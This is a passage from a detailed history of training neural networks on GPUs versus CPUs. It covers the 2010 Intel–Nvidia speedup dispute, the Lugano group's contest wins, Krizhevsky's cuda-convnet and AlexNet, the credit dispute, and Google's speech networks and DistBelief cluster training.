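Nvidia answered within two days in a blog post by Andy Keane, who ran its GPU computing business (quoted in De Maesschalck, 2010, *Intel: GPUs are only up to 14 times faster than CPUs*). Keane wrote that in 26 years he could not recall a company promoting benchmarks in which its competitor was ten times as fast. He said the GTX 280 was from Nvidia's previous generation and that Nvidia believed Intel had run the GPU code "right out-of-the-box", without optimising it. He added that hundreds of developers had seen speedups of 100 times or more. According to TechSpot, at least seven organisations cited speedups of more than 100 times, and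 one cited 300.

The complaint about the old chip was fair. Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues at Berkeley pointed out in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms* that the GPU had gone on sale in June 2008 and the CPU in October 2009. The CPU was also made with a newer process, with features of 45 nanometres instead of 65. They described the gap as almost a full generation of chips and criticised Intel's paper for not mentioning it.

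The complaint about untuned GPU code was weak, at least for neural networks. For matrix multiplication, Lee and colleagues had used CUBLAS, Nvidia's own library, which researchers would also use. The 100-fold speedups Keane cited were real, but their size depended on the CPU programs the developers started from.

Keane made a better point in remarks reported in Parrish's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*. The real myth, he said, was that any developer could easily get good performance from a multicore CPU. HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* similarly argued that Intel's hand-tuned CPU code might not resemble what programmers write in practice. Intel responded that Nvidia had taken one small part of the paper out of context and that CPUs remained the best choice for the vast majority of applications.

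In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb objected that Intel had ignored price. A Core i7-960 cost about $570, while AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a newer card with 4.4 times the peak speed of the GTX 280, cost about $390. He multiplied Intel's 2.5-times speedup by 4.4, adjusted for price and concluded that a modern GPU gave at least 16 times as much computing per dollar. He assumed, without testing it, that the AMD card would come as close to its peak speed in real programs as the Nvidia card did. All five neural-network groups used Nvidia cards and CUDA, so they would have had to rewrite their code to use the AMD card.

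He also corrected one of Intel's numbers. The lower peak speed in Intel's paper, 311 billion operations per second, counts one operation per arithmetic unit in each clock cycle. But each unit can multiply and add in the same cycle, and matrix multiplication consists of such pairs, so the relevant peak is 622 billion. Intel itself measured 364 billion operations per second on the GPU, which would have been impossible if the peak were 311 billion.

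Anderson and colleagues tried to explain why people kept misunderstanding each other. A scientist who moves a slow program to a GPU wants to know how much faster the work gets, and so compares the new program with the old one. They wrote that a speedup of 10 to 100 is "commonplace and realistic" in that sense, but that it measures the benefit of rewriting a program and should never be presented as a comparison of chips. A chip designer needs both programs to be as good as possible, with full details of the hardware and the data. They thought that Intel's paper also fell short of this standard, because it did not describe the data sets. One of its kernels multiplies matrices that are mostly zeros, and there the storage format alone can change the speed of the same GPU by a factor of 35. This objection does not affect the figure that matters most for neural networks, because the matrices in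 fully connected layers have few zeros.

Two groups that did not sell chips supported parts of Intel's argument. For *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech tuned three scientific programs for both CPUs and GPUs. In a simulation of interacting particles, their GPU version was 30 to 60 times as fast as an untuned program on one CPU core, as earlier work had led them to expect. After they tuned the CPU version and ran it on eight cores, it performed within about 10% of a program that used two GPUs. However, these programs access memory irregularly, and the group distinguished them from "completely regular" work such as multiplying full matrices, where GPUs do best.

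Gregg and Hazelwood, in *Where is the Data?*, measured the copying time that Intel had left out. Once they included it, many GPU kernels took between two and 50 times as long. Even large matrix multiplications took almost twice as long on a fast card. Faster GPUs slowed down by a larger factor, because they finished the arithmetic sooner but copied data over the same slow link.

This penalty nearly disappears in neural network training because the weights stay on the card. Scherer and Behnke found the transfer time negligible. In measurements by Strigl and colleagues, who sent their images one by one, copying took less than a tenth of the time. Training was one of the few uses proposed for GPUs in these years that suited both the arithmetic units and the memory.

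### How large the advantage was

The Stanford and Intel results are consistent when measured the same way. Stanford's largest RBM needed about 450 trillion operations for a million examples. Intel's library reached 94 billion operations per second on a Core i7-960, so it would take 80 minutes. Raina and colleagues measured 35 hours on their dual-core machine and 29 minutes on their GPU, a speedup of 73. That speedup splits into three factors. The i7 had twice the peak speed of the older CPU. Intel's library came far closer to its chip's peak than the Stanford program did, which gives a factor of about 13. The remaining factor of 2.8 is the GPU's advantage over the i7 running Intel's library.

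On the chips Intel chose, an expert would thus have made a program about three or four times as fast by switching from the CPU to the GPU. A speech recognition study that Anderson and colleagues recommended as a model comparison found a similar speedup. The program was adapted separately to a quad-core i7 and a GTX 280. It ran 3.4 times as fast as a single-core version on the CPU and 10.5 times as fast on the GPU, so the GPU was about three times as fast as the whole CPU.

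The newest card, Nvidia's GTX 480, which Gregg and Hazelwood used in their tests, had 480 arithmetic units running at 1.4 GHz, for a peak of about 1,345 billion operations per second, 2.2 times that of the GTX 280. If its real speed rose as much as its peak, the expert's advantage over the i7-960 would have grown to between six and eight times.

A researcher with ordinary code would have seen a much larger speedup. Compared with a plain program on one core, GPUs ran convolutional networks 95 to 140 times faster, and Cireşan's 40-fold speedup for fully connected networks probably had a similar baseline. Stanford's results suggest that researchers who used a tuned library on an ordinary dual-core machine could expect a speedup of 13 to 16 times for networks of up to four million weights. Few people who trained neural networks wrote CPU code like Intel's, so these were the speedups available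 to most of them.

Keane's argument about the difficulty of programming CPUs is weaker for neural networks than for other work, because most of their computation was matrix multiplication, which others had already tuned. A researcher with a plain C program could have gotten much of an expert's speed by calling Intel's library or Goto BLAS, which is much less work than learning CUDA. The GPU's advantage over that faster program would have been smaller. Google's engineers later showed how much careful tuning could speed up neural networks on CPUs.

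Even so, a speedup of three or four times was hard to get any other way. A graphics card cost a few hundred dollars and went into a computer the researcher already had. Strigl and colleagues paid about €900 for their whole machine in the autumn of 2009. Matching the card with CPUs would have taken three or four i7 chips at about $570 each, plus computers to put them in. The researcher would then have had to divide the training among those computers, which both the Stanford and Lugano groups considered difficult because they would have to exchange the weights constantly.

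Cireşan's record network took just under five days to train on the GPU. It would have taken about six months at the speed of the group's own CPU program, but about three weeks on an i7-960 with code that used all of the chip's memory bandwidth.

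## 2011 and 2012: contest wins, cuda-convnet and AlexNet

After setting the MNIST record with plain networks, Cireşan and his colleagues in Lugano wrote GPU code for convolutional ones. From May 2011 their networks won a series of image-recognition contests, but most computer vision researchers kept using their existing methods. Opinion began to shift in October 2012, after two graduate students and their supervisor in Toronto won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points with networks trained on two gaming cards.

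### The Lugano group's code

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues released a first version of the work on 1 February 2011 as *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. In the conference version later that year, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, they wrote that earlier GPU programs for convolutional networks either fixed the network design to suit the card or relied on general-purpose libraries. Their program let the user choose the number of layers, the number and size of the filters, and the connections between layers.

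A convolutional layer produces several grids of outputs, called maps, each responding to a different pattern in the image. In the forward pass, the program gives each map its own block of threads and each output its own thread. A block on the GTX 480 could hold only 1,024 threads, so maps with more outputs get one block per row. For each input map it is connected to, a thread multiplies the patch under its filter by the filter's weights. It then adds up all the products and stores the sum. Threads in a block use the same weights, so the card can fetch the weights together.

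The backward pass is harder to divide among threads. Each output's gradient must be passed back to every input that contributed to that output. The obvious method is to "push" the gradients, with each thread taking one output and adding its contribution to the gradient of each input under the filter. But neighbouring filter positions overlap, so many threads need to add to the same number at once. The card can do these additions one at a time, which is very slow, or store partial sums and combine them later, which requires many more memory accesses.

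Cireşan and colleagues had each thread "pull" instead. A thread takes one input, works out which outputs it fed, and collects their gradients, so no two threads ever write to the same place. If the filter is K pixels wide and moves S pixels at a time, the input at position i in a row feeds the outputs x for which

⌈(i − K + 1)/S⌉ ≤ x ≤ ⌊i/S⌋

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down, and the program ignores any x beyond the edge of the map. With a filter 5 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time, input 10 feeds outputs 3, 4 and 5. For the weight update, every pair of connected maps gets its own block, with one thread per weight.

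Nvidia's GTX 400 and 500 series, the "Fermi" generation, had a new cache that programs could both read and write. The group used this cache for much of what programmers had previously done by hand with textures and shared memory. Moving their program from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 made it two to three times as fast, the kind of gain Steinkraus and colleagues had predicted in 2005. The GTX 480's peak arithmetic speed was only about 2.2 times that of the GTX 280, a slightly slower card than the 285, so where the speedup approached threefold, some of it probably came from the cache.

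The GPU ran small networks a little over ten times as fast as a compiler-optimised program on a Core i7-920, and the largest more than 60 times as fast. One pass through NORB, a set of photographs of toys, took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. These networks needed about five passes, and the group trained the best design 100 times from different random starting weights to see how much the results varied. That comes to 12 days on one card, three days on the four cards in their machine, or two years on the CPU.

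The 60-fold speedup has the same weakness as the speedups of 2009 and 2010. The GTX 480's peak speed was only about 16 times that of the i7-920, so the CPU program must have run far below the chip's peak. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber later put the usual gain at 50 to 100 times over "serial code", meaning code that uses one core (*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2012).

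A timing in that paper suggests a smaller gain. The forward pass alone took 27 hours on a CPU for almost a million handwritten Chinese characters. The forward pass is about a third of the work, so a full training pass would have taken about 80 hours. The full pass took 3.4 hours on the GPU, a speedup of about 24 times.

### The contests of 2011

The Lugano networks won four contests in a row, according to *2011* (Schmidhuber, 2021), an essay for the tenth anniversary of the network, which the group's head now calls DanNet. The first two wins were in 2011, for Chinese handwriting on 15 May and traffic signs in August. The other two were in 2012, for splitting images into regions in March and finding dividing cells in cancer tissue in September. Hsu incorrectly places all four in 2011.

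The traffic sign contest is the best documented. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes how its authors, who organised the contest, cut more than 50,000 images of German road signs out of about ten hours of video and asked teams to sort them into 43 types. They also tested 32 volunteers on about 400 images each, and then had the best of another eight label all 12,630 test images.

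| Entrant | Errors on the test images |
|---|---|
| Lugano, 25 convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best person | 0.78% |
| Average person | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, one convolutional network | 1.69% |
| Random forests (many decision trees that vote) | 3.86% |
| Simple linear classifier | 4.32% |

The organisers published an error rate of 0.54% for the Lugano entry, though Schmidhuber gives 0.56%, a figure that often appears in accounts of the contest. The networks made 68 mistakes, compared with about 99 for the best person. More than 15% of the networks' mistakes came from a single overexposed sign. Training the 25 networks took 37 hours on four GPUs.

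In August 2011, a network trained on GPUs beat people at recognising images, but most computer vision researchers did not change their methods. Hsu attributes this to the data sets being too small, and the results support this explanation. Each image showed one sign, already cut out of its surroundings, and even the simple linear classifier got more than 95% right. The organisers remarked on how well it did with so little computing.

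The group also set its 2011 records on standard test sets by narrow margins. Its networks had error rates of 2.53% on NORB, where the previous best was 2.87%, and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, where the previous best was 20.40%. By February 2012 the group had cut the CIFAR-10 error rate to 11.21% by averaging the outputs of eight networks. This was a much bigger improvement, but the photographs were only 32 pixels wide.

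The field's attitude to neural networks mattered too. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the Toronto network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) and added a prologue for a 2017 reprint. In it they recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers, they wrote, believed that people had to design such systems by hand. This is the winners' account, but the 2012 ImageNet entries support it, since every other team in the main task still started from hand-designed descriptions of image patches.

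### cuda-convnet

Alex Krizhevsky, the graduate student who had posted convolution routines for the GTX 280 in 2010, started a public project called *cuda-convnet* on 29 June 2011. It was a C++ and CUDA program for training convolutional networks.

A user described a network in one text file and the training settings in another, without writing any CUDA. The layers could be arranged in any way that didn't loop data back. The user could choose fully connected layers, convolutional layers, or layers that use different filters at each position, along with several kinds of pooling, which shrinks a map by replacing each small square of numbers with one number, such as the largest. The user could also choose the function f and the loss function. The program could check its own gradients numerically, which helps to catch mistakes in new layers, and it could train on one batch while loading the next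 from disk.

Krizhevsky wrote that the new convolution code was several times as fast as his earlier routines. It avoided temporary copies where possible. It could also treat an image as having a border of zeros without storing the border, and move its filters several pixels at a time with no loss of efficiency.

Some of the speed came from fitting the work to the GPU. In the notes to a related routine, Krizhevsky advised users to apply 16 or 32 filters at each position of an image instead of one. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10* (Krizhevsky, 2010) had reported that batches of 128 images produced matrices whose dimensions were multiples of 64, which Nvidia cards multiplied about 50% faster. The Toronto team later trained its ImageNet networks with batches of 128.

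In Krizhevsky's 2010 paper, his best network had an error rate of 21.1% on CIFAR-10, and his largest networks took 81 hours to train on a GTX 280, including 45 hours of preliminary training on 1.6 million unlabelled images. With cuda-convnet he reached 18% in 20 minutes and 13% in 25 minutes. The hardware explains only a small part of this improvement, because he had also dropped the preliminary training, written better code and changed the networks. The project's best result, 11% in 75 minutes, probably dates from after March 2012. He added a step called response normalisation that month, and according to the ImageNet paper it lowered the error from 13% to 11%.

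The program needed a Fermi card, which in mid-2011 meant a GTX 400 or 500 series card or the equivalent from Nvidia's professional Tesla line. Krizhevsky had written his earlier code for GTX 280-class cards, and he warned that parts of it might not work on newer ones. The Lugano group had left memory accesses to the cache, so its code ran faster on a new card without extra work. Code tuned closely to one generation of cards could need rewriting for the next, and Krizhevsky rewrote his again in 2014 as cuda-convnet2.

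### AlexNet and its two cards

In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, another of Geoffrey Hinton's students in Toronto, persuaded Krizhevsky to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Hsu recounts that Sutskever believed networks would keep improving with more data, and that Krizhevsky was unusually good at getting speed out of GPUs. Krizhevsky extended cuda-convnet to use several GPUs and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The team entered the contest as SuperVision, and the network later became known as AlexNet.

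The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time. The later convolutional layers have between 256 and 384 smaller filters each. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has about 60 million weights.

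Based on the layer sizes in the paper, AlexNet's convolutional layers hold about 2.3 million weights, less than 4% of the total, but account for 92% of the multiplications because they use each weight at many positions. A fast convolution routine therefore sped up nearly all of the computation.

Krizhevsky's two cards were GTX 580s with 3 GB of memory each. In slides for the contest workshop, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that training used about 2 GB on each card, so the network would not have fitted on one. They put half of the filters on each card and limited the communication between the two:

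- The second, fourth and fifth layers take their input only from maps on the same card.
- The third layer and the three fully connected layers take input from both cards.

The cards could read each other's memory directly, without going through the computer's main memory. For the third layer, each card fetched 128 maps of 13 by 13 numbers per image, or about 11 MB per batch. This was a small load, since a batch took about half a second to process. Restricting the second, fourth and fifth layers to input from their own card also saved arithmetic. Taking input from both cards would have doubled the multiplications in each of those layers and raised the network's total by more than half.

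As a side effect of the split, in every run the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to shapes regardless of colour, and those on the other mostly to colour.

While the GPUs trained on one batch, the CPU loaded images for a later batch from disk, cut random 224-pixel squares out of 256-pixel images and flipped some of them left to right. The next batch was copied to the GPUs at the same time. The paper calls the altered images "in effect, computationally free", because the CPU would otherwise have been idle.

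### Five to six days of arithmetic

Krizhevsky trained the network for about 90 passes through the images, which took five to six days. Whenever the network stopped improving, he manually divided the learning rate by ten.

AlexNet's layer sizes imply about 0.72 billion multiply-adds for one image in the forward pass. (The workshop slides list 630 million connections.) With the backward pass, training on one image takes about 2.2 billion. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the organisers' slides (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), lists 1,281,167 training images. Ninety passes over them process 115 million images and take about 250 quadrillion multiply-adds, or 500 quadrillion operations if multiplications and additions are counted separately.

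That is slightly more than one trillion operations per second over five and a half days. A GTX 580 had 512 arithmetic units running at 1.54 GHz, and each could do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle. Its peak was therefore about 1.58 trillion operations per second, or 3.2 trillion for the pair, so training ran at about a third of peak speed. Nvidia's library had reached 59% of peak when Intel's engineers timed matrix multiplication on a GTX 280, but a training run also has to pool, normalise, exchange data between cards and check its progress on separate images.

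By the same rough calculation, one training run on a CPU would have taken about two months at the 94 billion operations per second that Intel's library reached on a Core i7-960. At the 14 billion that the Stanford group's CPU program reached at best, it would have taken more than a year.

Training time mattered because Krizhevsky trained the network more than once. About 66 runs of five and a half days fit in a year, but only six runs of two months. ImageNet (2012) lists the files Toronto submitted with the results, and the file names contain numbers as high as 146. The numbers may refer to versions the team tried, though these can't all have been full-length runs on one machine.

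### The result

The organisers released the 2012 images on 16 June, according to ImageNet. The Toronto team had done most of its experiments on the 2010 images, because only that year's test labels were public. On the 2010 test images, the network had a top-5 error of 17.0%. The best entry in 2010 had an error of 28.2%, and the best result published since was 25.7%.

| 2012 entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
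| Toronto, one network | 18.2% |
| Toronto, average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Toronto, the same five plus two that first trained on 15 million ImageNet images | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, University of Tokyo | 26.2% |

The usual comparison, 15.3% against 26.2%, is between seven networks, two of them trained on far more images, and a team that used only the standard data. The fairest figure for Toronto is 16.4%, from the networks trained only on the images the organisers supplied. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so averaging gave neither team a special advantage. Even Toronto's single network was eight points ahead of the runner-up.

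The best error in the contest had fallen only from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011. The Tokyo team, like the other strong entrants, trained a simple classifier on Fisher vectors, which summarise thousands of hand-designed measurements of small image patches. The ImageNet organisers later reported that the Toronto network beat the Tokyo entry in nearly all of the 1,000 categories, so its lead did not come from just a few easy subjects.

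Krizhevsky presented the work at the contest workshop in Florence that October. Veteran vision researchers there were not convinced, Hsu writes, but LeCun called it a turning point. According to the Toronto team, the field switched to deep networks over the next year or two.

### What the cards contributed

AlexNet differed from the other entries in its hardware, method and use of the data, so the contest result alone cannot show how much of its win was due to GPUs. The paper also reports the results of changing one thing at a time, which help separate these factors.

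| Element | Effect on top-5 error | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the function max(0, x) | No figure | Six times as fast on a small test network |
| Dropout | No figure, but severe overfitting without it | Roughly twice as many steps |
| Second card, with twice as many filters | 1.2 points lower | Slightly shorter |
| Response normalisation | 1.2 points lower | No figure |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.3 points lower | No figure |
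| Averaging guesses over ten crops of each image | 1.3 points lower | None |
| Averaging five networks | 1.8 points lower | Five times as much |

ReLU (the rectified linear unit) replaced the S-shaped functions used in most earlier networks. Those functions flatten out for large inputs, so the gradient is close to zero and the weights hardly change. ReLU, max(0, x), avoids this for positive inputs because its slope there is constant. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times as fast as one with the S-shaped tanh function. If the same factor applied to ImageNet, a run with tanh would have taken about a month on the two GTX 580s. Switching from an expert's CPU program to two GTX 580s brought a speedup of about 11 times, so this one-line change in the mathematics gave more than half as large a speedup as the change in hardware.

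Dropout reduced overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. For each training image, it set each output in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half, so that no unit could rely on particular others being present. Dropout made training take about twice as long, which was practical partly because ReLUs and the GPUs had already made training much faster.

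The amount of training data also limited the size of the network. Even 1.2 million images were not enough to stop a network of 60 million weights from overfitting, and without random crops and flips the team would have had to use a much smaller one. Faster hardware would have been of little use for a network of this size on earlier data sets, which had tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalled that "people did not believe in data" before it, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In a 2017 epilogue, the Toronto team called her data set "the essential missing ingredient".

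The second card was not needed to win. A network with about half as many filters, trained on one GTX 580, was only 1.2 points worse and would still have easily beaten the runner-up. The team noted that this comparison slightly favors the smaller network, because its last convolutional layer kept the full number of filters. The smaller network needs a little over half the arithmetic of the full one, so an expert could have trained it on a good CPU in about a month. Someone who already knew the design could therefore have won the 2012 contest without a GPU.

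But nobody knew the design beforehand, and finding it took a year of trial and error. The GPUs probably mattered most here, because they let a student with a home computer run each experiment in days instead of months. Without them, the student would have had to reach a good design in about six attempts, or find a large cluster of CPUs and a way to divide the training among its machines.

GPUs alone were not enough either. The Lugano group had GTX 580s, the same model that Krizhevsky used, in early 2011, and ImageNet had existed since 2009, but no one won the 2010 or 2011 ImageNet contest with a neural network. On CIFAR-10, the Lugano group's networks of February 2012, which used tanh, each had an error rate of about 16%, while Krizhevsky's code reached 11% with one network. The Lugano group got 11.21% by averaging eight networks. To some extent, then, a group with enough GPUs could make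 up for a less efficient method by training more networks.

### The source code and the dispute over credit

On 20 March 2025 the Computer History Museum in California published the original 2012 source code of AlexNet. Hsu, a curator there, had asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020. Google owned the rights, having bought the company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton set up, and the negotiations took five years. Part of the work was identifying the right version among many. Most programs named "AlexNet" on the internet are reconstructions from the paper.

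The 2012 paper pointed readers to cuda-convnet, but in July 2014 Krizhevsky listed training on several GPUs as a new feature of cuda-convnet2. So people who downloaded the original program probably could not have split a network between two GPUs as he had.

Hinton told the museum that Sutskever had wanted to do the project, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize". The University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved* dates his students' first use of GPUs for neural networks to the early 2000s. Hsu's date, the late 2000s, is much more plausible, since CUDA came out in 2007 and Krizhevsky's earliest posted routines used versions of it from 2009.

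Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Lugano group, disputes the usual story that deep learning on GPUs began with AlexNet, mainly because his group's networks had won four contests before October 2012. He calls AlexNet "similar" to them. He argues that ReLU and dropout helped but were not necessary to win vision contests, and that the only really important task at the time was to speed up known methods with GPUs. He also complains that the Toronto team did not cite the original work on either technique, which he traces to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969 for ReLU and Stephen Hanson in 1990 for dropout. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (Schmidhuber, 2013), he went further, writing that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google had adopted his group's GPU networks.

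Schmidhuber is right about the contests. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, also says that the Lugano group came a year before AlexNet, though he calls AlexNet the canonical example. But the Lugano group was not the first to train a convolutional network on a GPU, and its own 2011 paper cites earlier work at Microsoft, Bonn and Innsbruck. Schmidhuber compares his group's 60-fold speedup with Microsoft's fourfold speedup in 2006, but the two figures have different CPU baselines and come from graphics cards several generations apart.

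The claim that the Toronto group adopted the Lugano networks is harder to support. Krizhevsky had updated his own convolution routines by 28 May 2010, eight months before the Lugano group's first paper on convolutional networks, and cuda-convnet grew out of that work. These dates suggest that the Toronto group wrote its code independently. Krizhevsky did know the Lugano results. The AlexNet paper cites the Lugano group for the MNIST record and for the practice of altering training images, and it calls its two-card design "somewhat similar" to the Lugano group's columns, which were separate networks whose predictions the group averaged.

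Hinton has mostly stayed out of the argument. In April 2020 Schmidhuber published a long criticism of a prize that Honda had given Hinton, disputing six attributions of credit that he considered false or misleading. Hinton replied on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, according to Synced (2020). He also thought it unwise to debate academic credit with Schmidhuber in public, according to Analytics India Magazine. The exchange was largely about backpropagation and whether deep networks needed to be trained first on unlabelled data, so it did little to settle who deserves credit for the move to GPUs.

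The two sides are partly answering different questions. GPU-trained networks first beat their rivals in open competition in May 2011, but it was October 2012, 17 months later, before computer vision researchers found such a result hard to ignore.

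## 2011 to 2014: large companies choose between CPU clusters and GPUs

When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012, the largest published neural networks had been trained on CPUs at Google. The company owned many ordinary servers, and its engineers had written software that spread one network over dozens of them. Speech recognition groups had already begun to train on GPUs because their networks were small enough for a single card. In 2013 a Stanford group trained a network several times larger than Google's on 16 machines with GPUs. In spring 2014 Google reportedly spent $130 million on Nvidia's chips.

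### Speech recognition moves first

Speech recognisers in 2009 combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a sequence of short states, each a piece of a sound. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) scored how well each frame, a slice of audio 25 milliseconds long, matched each state. In the new design, a neural network did the scoring. Its input was several neighbouring frames, often 11, and its output was a probability for every state. A large recogniser had thousands of states.

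The first successes came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton in Toronto, reported that deep networks recognised the sounds in these recordings better than GMMs did. Microsoft, Google and IBM then tried the method on much larger tasks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the results on behalf of all four groups.

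| Task | Hours of training speech | Errors, GMM | Errors, network | Weights, millions | One pass on a GPU | One pass on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 19 | 33 minutes | 3 hours |
| IBM, broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 8 | 29 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Microsoft, Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 45 | 17 hours | 3.7 days |
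| Google, YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 22 | 1.5 days | 8 days |
| Google, Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 41 | 12 days | 64 days |

Errors are misrecognised words, except for Bing, where they are sentences with at least one mistake. Google also trained its Voice Input GMM on far more speech than the neural network.

The review does not give each group's hardware or training times, so the times in the table are estimates. They assume 100 frames per second of speech and three multiply-adds per weight for each frame. The GPU times assume a GTX 580 running at 500 billion operations per second, the average for each of AlexNet's two cards. The CPU times assume a Core i7-960 running at 94 billion operations per second, the speed Intel's library reached.

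By these estimates, the work quickly became too large for one machine. A pass through Microsoft's 24 hours of Bing recordings took only an afternoon, even on a CPU. A single pass through Google's Voice Input data took about as much arithmetic as all 90 of AlexNet's passes through its images. *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), the paper on the Voice Input network, used two data sets much larger than any that researchers had previously tried with this type of network.

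The training algorithm for GMMs divides easily among machines, which mattered a great deal to companies with data centres. Hinton and colleagues called the difficulty of using large clusters the biggest disadvantage of neural networks. The most effective remedy they knew in 2012 was to run the matrix operations on a GPU, which made training 10 to 100 times as fast, but they still considered training a serious bottleneck.

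Speech groups had good reasons to take on the difficulty of programming GPUs. Their networks were fully connected, which suited the cards, and even 45 million weights take up only 180 MB of memory. Neural networks also improved on GMMs, which had been refined for decades. On Switchboard, the network made a third fewer errors than a GMM system trained on the same recordings, and it did as well as a more elaborate GMM system trained on 2,000 hours of speech.

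### The best case for staying on CPUs

Training happens occasionally, but a voice search service has to run its network for every user. Google's engineers therefore had to decide whether to put GPUs in their data centres for running networks as well as training them. In December 2011, Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao described how fast careful programming could make networks run without GPUs, in *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*. They wrote that GPUs were still "the exception rather than the norm" in computing clusters because of their cost, the reliability of their components and the difficulty of programming them.

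Their test network had about 29 million weights. They timed it on one second of speech, or 100 frames, using an Intel Xeon server chip.

| Program | Seconds of computing per second of speech |
|---|---|
| Plain CPU code | 3.89 |
| Loops rearranged by hand | 3.09 |
| Vector instructions on four numbers at a time | 1.36 |
| 8-bit weights and newer vector instructions | 0.47 |
| The same, with frames in batches | 0.36 |
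| The same, computing only the outputs the recogniser needs | about 0.21 |
| Nvidia Tesla C2070, one frame at a time | 0.49 |
| Nvidia Tesla C2070, 128 frames at a time | 0.02 |

The biggest gain in speed after ordinary vector code came from storing each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which takes one byte instead of four. The chip then had to fetch about a quarter as much data, and one instruction could multiply 16 pairs of numbers. Rounding the weights did not reduce accuracy, as the recogniser got 14.9% of words wrong before and 14.8% after.

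The last gain came when the program computed a state's score only if the recogniser needed it. This saved time because a recogniser uses only 25% to 30% of the possible states at any moment, and the final layer, which scores the states, holds 55% of the weights.

Before the 8-bit weights, one recording in ten took more than 2.9 times its own length to process. Afterwards, that figure fell to 0.9 times, so a CPU could keep up with live speech. The CPU was slightly faster than the GPU when frames arrived one at a time.

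Vanhoucke and colleagues wrote that their techniques "extend readily" to training, but the most effective ones probably don't. An 8-bit weight would lose most of the corrections that training makes, as the weights on the 24-bit ATI card did in 2005. Training also has to compute the scores of all the states. It can use large batches, which a live recogniser can't wait for, and with these the GPU took 0.02 seconds and the CPU 0.36. If the CPU test used only one of the chip's four cores, as the description suggests, the whole chip would have been four or five times slower than the card. That is close to the gap that Intel's engineers measured in 2010.

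### How DistBelief spread training over a cluster

For training, Google built DistBelief, a software system that ran on thousands of CPU servers, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues described in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). They acknowledged that GPUs had made it practical to train networks of modest size, but objected that the speedup was small when a network did not fit in the card's memory, typically less than 6 GB. Researchers who used GPUs often shrank their data or their networks to avoid copying between CPU and GPU memory, which Dean and colleagues thought acceptable for speech but less so for high-resolution images. Their largest network had 1.7 billion weights, which take up 6.8 GB.

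DistBelief divided the work in two ways. The first was to split a single network across several machines, each of which computed some of the units. A machine sent a unit's value to another machine only if units there were connected to it, and it sent the value once, however many connections there were. This worked best when each unit was connected to a small patch of the layer below.

The network with 1.7 billion weights ran just over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, only about 15% of the ideal speedup. A fully connected speech network with 42 million weights ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. It slowed down on more than eight because the machines spent more time exchanging values than they saved on arithmetic.

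The second way was to train many copies of the network at once, each on its own share of the examples. The difficulty, which had put off the Stanford and Lugano groups in 2009 and 2010, was that all the copies have to work on the same weights. Google kept the weights on separate machines called parameter servers, each holding a fraction of them. Every copy repeated the same cycle:

1. It fetched the current weights from the parameter servers.
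2. It computed the gradients for one small batch of examples.
3. It sent the gradients to the parameter servers, which used them to adjust the weights.

The copies did not wait for one another, so by the time one sent in its gradients, others had usually changed the weights and the gradients were slightly out of date. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that little theory showed this was safe, but found that it worked remarkably well in practice.

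Two precautions helped. One copy trained alone for about ten hours before the others joined in. The servers also used Adagrad, a rule that gives every weight its own step size:

η = γ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_K²)

Here g₁ to g_K are all the gradients the weight has received so far and γ is a constant. A weight that has received large gradients changes in smaller steps, which limits the damage from outdated gradients.

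This design suited Google's data centres, where many programs shared the machines and any machine might fail or restart. If one did, only its copy of the network stopped. A second method in the same system, Sandblaster, ran up to 2,000 copies and gave them work in small pieces. Near the end of each batch, it gave the same unfinished piece to several copies and used the first result to arrive.

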